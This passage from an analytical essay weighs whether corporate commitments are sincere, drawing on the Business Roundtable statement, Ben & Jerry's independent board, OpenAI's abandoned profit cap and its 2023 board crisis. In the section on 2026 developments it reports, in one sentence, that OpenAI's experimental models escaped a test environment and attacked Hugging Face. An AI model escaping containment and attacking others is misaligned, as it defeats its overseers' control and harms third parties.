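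Joining a voluntary initiative was a poor guide to a company's conduct. Sixteen of the 17 companies had joined the United Nations Global Compact, whose members monitor their own compliance, but the one that had not joined was among the best at carrying out its policies. Companies that carried out their policies well did so either because they expected business opportunities from it or because their managers agreed about what the company owed to society.

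These results are only suggestive, because each pattern is based on three companies. Crilly and colleagues also deliberately included some companies that had not followed through, so the study cannot show how common either pattern is. But an outsider can use it to look at how a policy fails. Calculation is the likelier cause if the policy fails everywhere in the same convenient way, while a company that follows it in one division and ignores it in another may simply be badly organized.

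### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that corporations should deliver value to all their stakeholders, including workers, customers and communities, not only to shareholders. Luigi Zingales, one of the two economists who made the amoral drift argument, called the statement "a marketing ploy with no real bite", according to Fortune (2021).

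Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School began by asking the signatories who had approved the decision to sign. They reasoned that boards normally make major decisions and would have wanted a say in a change of corporate purpose. They reported in The Wall Street Journal (2020) that 47 of the 48 companies that answered had signed without board approval. Only about 30% of the signatories replied, but companies whose boards had approved the statement would, if anything, have been more willing to reply.

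A commentary published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020) noted that this inference depends on a theory of how a chief executive who took the statement seriously would have behaved. Such an executive might have meant every word and still have considered signing a personal endorsement that needed no vote.

The second check, whether the companies had changed their governance documents, is harder to explain away. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reviewed the documents of more than 130 signatories and found no move toward a purpose that favored stakeholders, according to Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement mostly for show says study* (2021). JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Amazon and Pfizer were among the companies that had changed nothing. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible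 Firms Walk the Talk?*, examined conduct and found no evidence that the signatories behaved as the statement described.

Defenders of the signatories replied that nothing needed to change, because the statement described what boards were already free to do. Directors can usually justify treating workers and customers well on the ground that it pays shareholders in the long run. Roe (2019) reports that some skeptics also thought the statement restated executives' freedom to run their companies as they saw fit, and that it differed little from the Roundtable's earlier ones.

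If the defense is right, the statement was never a constraint, because it forbade nothing. Signing it required no visible sacrifice, a chief executive could usually sign it alone, and no outsider gained the power to enforce it. The statement is a good example of cheap talk, but the figure of 47 out of 48 does not measure how often companies break binding promises.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

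Ben & Jerry's had a legally binding constraint. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board to close the deal, on terms that Fried and Reiter describe. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and its brand. It could block any use of the trademark, including a license, that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of money and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff ultimately reported.

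For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. By the board's account, the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever gave way after the board objected that this would devastate the local economy. The directors considered suing Unilever several times but did not.

The board and Unilever broke openly over Israel. Avi Zinger had made the ice cream there under license since the late 1980s, and sold it both in Israel and in territory Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2021 the board decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in that territory. Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew Zinger's license at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the territory in practice meant leaving Israel. The chief executive nevertheless had a sentence added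 to the announcement saying the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that it had not agreed to this.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the company faced lawsuits in both countries. Its shares lost almost $10 billion in value within a short period. Fried and Reiter emphasize this loss, but Unilever had published disappointing results around the same time, so nobody knows how much of the fall was due to the ice cream dispute. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of a company then worth about $150 billion.

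Zinger was among those who sued. In June 2022, six months before his license would have expired, Unilever settled by making him the owner of the business in Israel and the disputed territory, with the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. This let him sell the ice cream there indefinitely. The board sued Unilever in July and settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select with Unilever's consent, and agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides then disagreed about that agreement, and the board sued again in November 2024.

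Unilever had already announced that it would spin off its ice cream brands. The new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, began trading in December 2025 and changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A retroactive nine-year term limit removed Mittal and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct, which left only the parent's two appointees on the board. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

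### The four tests applied to Ben & Jerry's

If the board's story about the factory is true, the constraint first visibly bound in 2008, and Unilever bore the cost. It bound again in July 2021, and within a year Unilever had found a way around it. Signaling predicts that a constraint will survive a modest sacrifice and fail at a large one, but it does not explain why Unilever accepted the board. Unilever did so because the directors of the company it wanted to buy would not sell without it. Those directors were constraining the buyer rather than themselves, much as Seip would have expected.

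The amendment rights at Ben & Jerry's were weaker than they looked. The rule on removing directors appeared to protect the board from Unilever, the company's owner, but Unilever could sell a business without the board's consent, and through the chief executive it controlled the website where the board's decisions appeared. It also controlled the money, and in June 2025 it cut off funding to the company's charitable foundation, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit. Unilever's successor then rewrote the bylaws. Some of this may have been illegal, but the 2022 lawsuit ended in a settlement, and the later one was still open when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. To estimate the chance that an owner will escape a constraint, an outsider has to look at all of the owner's powers, including those unrelated to the constraint on paper.

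The social mission had long been part of Ben & Jerry's marketing, but investors heard a less favorable account of its governance. Shareholders sued Unilever, alleging that it had misled them about the boycott and its dispute with the board, but a court dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown an intent to deceive. By November 2025 Magnum's own securities filing warned that the governance of Ben & Jerry's might pose risks to the group's reputation and operations, a warning that a company hoping to impress investors with the board would be unlikely to give.

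van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, reached a kinder verdict on the board. The independent directors' formal control had proved "surprisingly resilient", and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises did. That was a fair reading in the spring of 2025, but by the following January every independent director had gone. Another of van den Hoek's conclusions has aged better: that the founders' company sealed its fate when it sold itself, because whoever owns a company eventually shapes it.

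### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter instead see this as a case of guardians doing too much rather than too little, causing "double trouble" for investors and mission alike. They argue that such guardians answer to nobody and that their mission is too open-ended for a pay scheme to reward, so little restrains a board that misjudges its power or cares more about taking a stand than about the result. The Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the disputed territory, but their attempt led to the seller getting a permanent right to continue. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of its chief executive in 2023, and think that Anthropic's investor override lowers the risk by making the company's guardians weaker.

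The Ben & Jerry's half of this argument is open to question. Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights against the directors' wishes. If the board had been able to stop that transfer, the license would have expired and the mission, as the directors understood it, would have prevailed. The outcome can therefore be blamed as easily on the directors having too little power as on their using too much. Fried and Reiter also argue that a boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which its articles call nonpartisan. The directors maintained that the boycott was within the mission, and no court has decided the question.

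The sample is also very small. Of Fried and Reiter's three firms, only two had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a public crisis. Even if each such firm had only a one-in-three chance of a crisis, there would be a one-in-nine chance that both had one. Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities depend on the company's profits, and Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have no outside investors. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave very few firms to generalize from. Fried and Reiter do not claim that such guardians always fail.

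Fried also discloses having served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but does not say which dispute or which side. This is a reason for some caution about how the paper divides the blame, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What AI companies can borrow as a base rate

The most useful figure is the 52 percent of pay plans that never produced an award. It applies best to policies that a company writes, controls and carries out alone, such as AI developers' safety policies. For these, a 50 percent chance that the company will follow through seems a sensible starting estimate. The figure applies much less well to trusts and nonprofit boards, because they give someone outside management part of the power.

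Even safety policies match these pay plans only loosely. A board could make awards under a pay plan on the day it adopted one, whereas years may pass before a developer has to act on a promise to hold back a dangerous model. The 52 percent figure covers only plans that boards never put into effect, so it doesn't show how many of the others survived once they became expensive. It also comes from one country in one period, and the buyback study drew on a similar set of large companies, so the two results are not really independent.

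The signs of an empty policy probably apply to AI developers better than the rate of empty policies does. No company in the pay study started making awards late, so a useful check is whether a developer promptly did whatever its policy allowed it to do at once, such as appointing the trustees, naming the responsible official or paying for the tests. A company that has neglected one such promise deserves less trust on the next. The developers who first adopted a device deserve somewhat more credit than those who copied it after it had become respectable. A chief executive who dominates the board is also a bad sign, but the buyback results suggest that it should raise the estimated chance of an empty policy only a little.

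Differences in public scrutiny are harder to account for. AI companies attract far more scrutiny than a pay plan did in 1987, which should make an empty promise riskier. But shareholders in the 1980s had money at stake and had the relevant document, and they still paid for plans that did nothing.

There is no independent base rate for mission guardians. Only one of Fried and Reiter's three firms, Ben & Jerry's, is outside AI. The other two are OpenAI and Anthropic, so using the three-firm count to judge those companies would be circular.

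## OpenAI's cap on investor profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a research laboratory in California. Its founders wanted to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders, so there were no investor profits to cap. In a history of its structure, OpenAI (2024) says that donors gave $137 million in cash and that cloud providers added computing credits. By 2019 the laboratory's leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was more than donations would cover. They define AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

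### How the cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new partnership, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Each investor agreed with OpenAI in advance on a maximum return, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

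An investor's total payout was therefore the smaller of two amounts:

- what the investor's stake had earned
- the agreed multiple × the sum invested

Suppose a first-round investor put in $10 million and so could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $600 million, the investor would keep all of it and the cap would have no effect. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion and any later returns.

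The 100-fold limit applied to very little of the money invested in OpenAI. The first round raised just over $100 million, so its investors' total returns were capped at just over $10 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year, but Fortune (2019) reported that it was not part of the first round. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* points out that OpenAI negotiated a multiple with each later investor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently meaning for new investments. OpenAI has not published the later multiples.

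Altman explained the cap by saying that if OpenAI built AGI, it might capture a share of the world's future wealth so large that it would be "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that if OpenAI succeeds, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* quotes both remarks. It appeared in Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, a critic of OpenAI's later actions.

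### When the cap could have bound

Strictly, the cap would have bound only when OpenAI would otherwise have owed an investor more than the agreed maximum. That was a long way off. OpenAI was still losing money in June 2026, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

Investors pay for what a stake may eventually earn, so a cap lowers its price as soon as very large returns look possible. A commenter on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit control* calculated that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would have reached 100 times their money, on paper, at the 2025 valuation of $300 billion. The valuation needed was probably higher, because each new issue of shares leaves early investors with a smaller fraction of the company. If later rounds had halved that fraction, OpenAI would have had to be worth $600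 billion. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, it was worth about $500 billion in October 2025 and $1.25 trillion in November 2026.

Single-digit caps could limit payouts much sooner. OpenAI's valuation was $157 billion in October 2024 and rose about eightfold in the next two years. So the caps had become a real concern for investors by the time OpenAI removed them, even though no payout had reached one.

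### From a rising cap to no cap

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported the first loosening of the cap, which would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not announced the change, and still had not acknowledged it when *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* appeared. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment passes 200 times after four years, 600 after ten and 3,800 after twenty. An investor who had not yet reached the limit would never reach it unless the stake's earnings grew faster than 20 percent a year. If the reports are right, OpenAI had replaced a fixed limit on returns with a rather generous limit on their growth rate.

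In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit, and OpenAI published the plan that December. A public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary stock would run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and spend its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI's post mentioned the caps only in its history of the 2019 structure and did not say what would happen to them, but Fortune (2024) reported that limits on investor returns were likely to change. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, worried that having a rich nonprofit alongside it would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company".

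OpenAI partly retreated in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, then published a letter from Altman to employees that dropped the caps in favor of "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Much of the press treated the concession on control as a victory for OpenAI's opponents. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, in *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means*, called the reversal a smart business choice because it might spare OpenAI a long fight with Delaware while still giving shareholders ordinary stock.

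The recapitalization took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. All of them own the same kind of stock, with no cap on returns, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

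Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* describes reports that investors in the two latest funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. The nonprofit kept control on paper, yet the investors did not take their money back, and SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion. Obsolete infers that they accepted the end of the profit caps instead. If so, they cared more about their returns than about the nonprofit board's control.

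### Who could change the cap

The caps were terms in private agreements between OpenAI and its investors. Raising a cap hurt the nonprofit, so its board was responsible for refusing increases. The 2019 rules gave the board some protection by allowing only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership. Only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

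These rules could not keep the same people on the board. Of the eight directors OpenAI named in March 2019, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo were still there in October 2025, two years after the board dismissed Altman and lost the struggle that followed. The rules also did not cover looser business ties. Obsolete cites research by two watchdog groups that found three of the directors run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its success. The board approved the recapitalization unanimously.

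Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits* that Microsoft could veto any change to its own profit rights. Such a veto protects an investor against a lower cap but does not prevent a higher one. The investors with conditional funding had more leverage, which OpenAI had given them by agreeing to their terms. Schelling's house buyer made a bet that would cost him $5,000 if he gave way, whereas OpenAI accepted terms under which it stood to lose $26.6 billion if it kept its constraint.

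That left the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's supervises charitable assets. Either could have gone to court to block the plan. They did not stand to gain from OpenAI's profits, and OpenAI could not replace them. But they were open to political pressure, because both are elected and OpenAI executives reportedly talked of leaving California if the restructuring failed.

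### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware opened its review in October 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI dropped the idea of removing the nonprofit from oversight after "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. OpenAI says it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and holding a "constructive dialogue" with both offices.

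The fullest list of conditions is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are these:

- The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give these shares up.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests.
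- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and its chair may not sit on the PBC's board.
- The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or issue most kinds of new voting stock.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

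The last condition gives California time to react but no automatic veto. The memorandum itself is firmer, because neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the company's structure before and after the change. The statement, which is the table's main source, comes from Not For Private Gain, a group of former staff and legal advocates who had opposed the plan.

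| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Caps, set investor by investor | Ordinary stock; future of the caps not stated | Ordinary stock, no caps |
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | PBC's own board | Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them; shareholders can also remove some |
| Mission and profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
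| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus the warrant |
| AGI, once it exists | Nonprofit governs it | No special role for the nonprofit | No role beyond safety decisions and the choice of directors |
| Attorneys general | Oversee the business through the nonprofit | Almost no oversight | Oversee the Foundation's use of its powers and compliance with the conditions |

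Not For Private Gain judged the outcome much better than the proposal but much weaker than the old structure. Its main concern was that the two boards had nearly the same members. Everyone on the Foundation's board except the committee chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board, so the Foundation's power to dismiss PBC directors was mostly a power over its own board members. The PBC's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

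### Was the change necessary and fair?

OpenAI's main argument is about capital. It expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars and wrote in December 2024 that investors at this scale wanted conventional stock. It also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's control. Later events partly support this argument. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026 and had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers by July, Deutscher reports. Nobody can know how much it would have raised in the same market with the cap in place.

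Luigi Zingales, the economist who made the amoral drift argument, replied that a cap of 100 times does not really limit a company's ability to raise money. This is persuasive for the first investors, who would hardly have refused a hundredfold return, but less so for investors with single-digit caps. Even then, OpenAI might have offered new investors uncapped stock without lifting the caps on money it had already received. Part of its difficulty in raising capital also came from a restriction dating from its 2019 partnership with Microsoft, which the two companies' October 2025 deal removed, according to Fortune.

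Altman also argued in his May 2025 letter that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. This argument is weak where the cap is high. If competition holds OpenAI's profits down to an ordinary level, investors never reach a 100-fold cap, so it costs them nothing. It costs them money only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, which is the case OpenAI adopted it for. Obsolete suggests that investors wanted the caps gone because they had started to think this outcome possible.

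Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take out a total of *C*, and OpenAI pays out *V* over its lifetime. Leaving aside its small direct stake, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C* under the old terms once *V* exceeded *C*. Under the new ones it receives 0.26*V*, assuming that new shares never dilute its stake. The old terms were better if

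*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > 1.35*C*.

If *C* were $300 billion, an invented figure, the break-even point would be about $405 billion. If OpenAI pays out only $200 billion, the Foundation gets $52 billion, compared with almost nothing under the cap. If OpenAI pays out $3 trillion, the Foundation gets $780 billion plus whatever the warrant yields, compared with $2.7 trillion under the cap. The recapitalization therefore gave the Foundation more if payouts are modest and much less if they are extremely large, which is the case the cap was meant for. OpenAI has disclosed neither the caps nor the size of the warrant, so outsiders cannot work out the real figures.

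OpenAI prefers to compare the Foundation with other charities. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, called it one of the best resourced philanthropic organizations ever and promised $25 billion for work on health and on resilience to AI. By December 2026 it was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Even a charity this rich could still have sold something for too little.

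The warrant pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that this gives the Foundation a financial reason to favor speed, even though the Foundation's committee must decide whether to hold a model back.

### The mission statement and the publicity

OpenAI's description of its purpose changed along with its structure. In 2015, it stated a goal free of any need for financial return. In 2019, the year it took on investors, it rephrased its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The mission statement in its annual tax filings still referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", without a need for financial return, until OpenAI dropped both "safely" and the mention of financial return in the filing for 2024.

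The omission of "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return attracted attention, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI gave up nothing by including the word or leaving it out. OpenAI had also used the shorter wording in public for years. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general still described the mission as including the safe development of AGI, and OpenAI's memorandum with California kept the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The memorandum's rules on safety decisions will matter more than the wording in the tax return.

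OpenAI described the cap fairly accurately at first. In its 2019 announcement, it said it would negotiate multiples with each investor separately and warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". This was a very loose exit clause, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether the world had changed, but it was public. TechCrunch noted at the time that some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only.

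OpenAI's publicity about the caps became less reliable in 2023, when Altman cited them in Senate testimony as a safeguard for the mission and the press reported their 20 percent annual rise. If the reports are correct, legislators heard about a stronger limit than the one in the contracts. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later asked why safeguards that Altman had told Congress were important in 2023 had become obstacles in 2024. OpenAI's present description, *Our structure*, is also incomplete. It states that the Foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time, but omits the shareholders' power to remove some of them.

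### Developments in 2026

In May 2026 a judge dismissed Elon Musk's suit to undo OpenAI's conversion, because the jury found that he had sued too late. OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, filed confidential papers for a public offering in June, and it now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile it sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short even with the caps removed, and the company cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

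The coming offering has drawn attention to the Class N shares. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) points out that these shares let the Foundation control the board even if it sells its whole 26 percent stake, and wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. The arrangement has an advantage for the mission, because the Foundation can spend its wealth without losing its vote. But it would also let directors with almost no money at stake govern a company that the public had paid for.

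OpenAI has met at least one of the deadlines in its agreement. In September 2026, about six weeks before the one-year deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director without a seat on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The pay-plan studies suggested checking whether a company promptly does what it can do at once, and the appointment narrowly passes that check.

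Both attorneys general have since acted against OpenAI over an incident in July 2026, when its experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served an investigative subpoena. California's attorney general sued both the Foundation and the PBC. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which apply to any company, so the suit does not yet test the special conditions of 2025.

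### Reading the evidence

No payout to OpenAI's investors reached the cap, and nobody at the company is known to have turned down money because of it. In 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees and no products, so a promise to give away returns above 100 times the investment looked like a small sacrifice to anyone who doubted its forecasts. It was a large one if the founders believed those forecasts, but only they know whether they did. The reduction of the cap to single-digit multiples by 2021 is better evidence of good faith, because OpenAI had said that later multiples would be lower, and higher caps would presumably have brought in more money.

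The loosening of the cap suggests instead that it was mainly a signal. OpenAI reportedly raised the cap by 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made enormous profits easier to imagine, and abolished it once investors could foresee reaching it. Both changes to existing caps favored investors, though people still learning how to design a cap might also have found an existing one too generous. A change of leadership doesn't explain the removal, because Altman was chief executive when OpenAI adopted the cap and announced its removal himself. This evidence is perhaps two or three times as probable if the cap was mainly a signal as it is if the cap was sincere. The ratio is not higher because OpenAI did need capital, and sincere people might also have loosened the cap to get it.

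In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, although Delaware was already reviewing its intentions. OpenAI would very probably have ended that control without the attorneys general, so its survival is poor evidence that the company's leaders in 2024 and 2025 were sincere.

In 2015, OpenAI's founders chose a legal form overseen by regulators whom nobody at OpenAI could dismiss. That choice turned out to be the most valuable part of the design for people who rely on the constraint. But every Delaware charity answers to the attorney general, and founders who wanted donations, tax exemption or a good name among researchers would have picked the same form. The regulators' power is therefore about equally likely whether the founders were sincerely binding themselves or signaling. A document from 2015 in which they discuss that power could change this assessment.

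The attorneys general also treated the profit cap differently from nonprofit control. Delaware's stated aims were to keep the safety mission first, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to see that the nonprofit was treated fairly financially, for which the office hired its own financial adviser. Under the third aim, the right to profits above the caps was an asset that the charity could exchange for stock at a fair price. A founder could not have relied on charity law to preserve a profit cap.

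## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit board's control over OpenAI's management was tested in November 2023, unlike the company's profit cap, which no investor ever reached. On 17 November the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later they reinstated him. This is the clearest case of a board using a formal right of control against the management of an AI developer. It is also unusually well documented, because most of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026.

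### What the board could legally do

The nonprofit's directors fully controlled the company that employed the staff and took investors' money. They chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them. As far as Fried and Reiter could establish, the directors' only obligation was to carry out the mission. Each investor received a notice warning that the mission came before any obligation to make a profit and recommending that they view the investment "in the spirit of a donation." Microsoft owned 49 percent of the company but had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

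A nonprofit's board ordinarily has the power to dismiss its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors are responsible for choosing and evaluating its chief executive. They may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

For a long time, though, there were not enough votes to remove Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another co-founder, had considered removing him for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a copy of his pretrial testimony from October 2025, he thought it impossible until several directors had left for other reasons and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. Six directors remained, including Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman. The other four,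 enough for a majority, were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

### Five days in November

The directors told Altman he was dismissed on a video call at noon on a Friday, and told Microsoft only moments before. Their public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its oversight. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest.

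Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return, by Fried and Reiter's account, and Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for it too. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but didn't think these qualified. That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever opposed the idea and the others were much more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

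On Sunday the board told staff that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied at trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

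By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it. Sutskever did too, so all three founders who had been on the board on Friday morning now wanted the dismissal reversed. On Wednesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

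### Formal and practical amendment rights

The board kept its legal power to dismiss Altman all week, and reinstating him was its own decision. Explaining the outcome requires distinguishing two kinds of amendment rights. A formal right, which the board held, is the power to change or waive a constraint under the constraint's own terms. A practical right is the ability to make the formal right's holder use it as one wishes, usually by threatening to leave or to withhold money. Staff and Microsoft held the practical right, but they needed each other to use it. The staff would have had to scatter among many employers without Microsoft's offer, and Microsoft would have been hiring only two executives if the staff had not been willing to follow.

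Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" for the directors as they considered how best to serve the mission, California Insider reports. Before the offer, the directors were choosing between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI without him. Afterwards, refusing to reinstate him probably meant an almost empty OpenAI, with the same people doing the same work under Altman at Microsoft, without a nonprofit overseeing them. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably prefer to take him back, so appointing directors more devoted to the mission would not have solved the problem.

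Microsoft had its own reasons to act. Nadella testified that it had taken on a "massive dependency" by leaving much of its core AI development to OpenAI, according to GeekWire.

### Employees as superstakeholders

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the staff's behavior largely by how OpenAI paid them. A young company with little cash has to pay scarce engineers partly in equity. Employees on a plain salary mainly want a stable employer and gain little from a risky but profitable strategy. For employees with equity, a share in enormous gains can outweigh the risk of failure, especially if they are engineers who could find another job within days. The chapter calls such employees, and suppliers like Microsoft with a similar stake, "superstakeholders". They want profit as shareholders do, but unlike ordinary shareholders they can cripple the company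 by leaving. OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders but had no comparable protection against its workforce.

In November 2023 many employees had a concrete financial interest because they were waiting to sell shares to investors led by Thrive. They had had few earlier chances to sell. After the dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered marking OpenAI's equity down to zero. The Thrive-led sale closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, a stake worth $1 million at the old valuation was worth about $2.8 million at the new one.

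Having a financial interest in the outcome does not prove that employees signed the letter because of it, and the chapter acknowledges that its account is speculative. Sutskever, who held equity, testified that he had not worried about losing it and had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. People seldom testify that they did something for the money, so these statements are limited evidence. But Campbell's reason would also have applied to an employee with no equity. And once most employees had signed, anyone who refused faced staying at a company that might soon have no staff. The letter is therefore good evidence of the employees' power but weaker evidence of their motives.

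If the argument is right, OpenAI created the opposition in 2019, when it moved its staff out of the nonprofit and gave them equity. The chapter considers two remedies. A company could grant fewer shares when it misses safety goals, or it could pay staff in cash raised from debt that converts into equity if the founders abandon the mission. But safety is hard to measure, and few investors want such debt. Since neither remedy was easy, the absence of one is weak evidence about whether the founders were sincere.

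### What the directors knew

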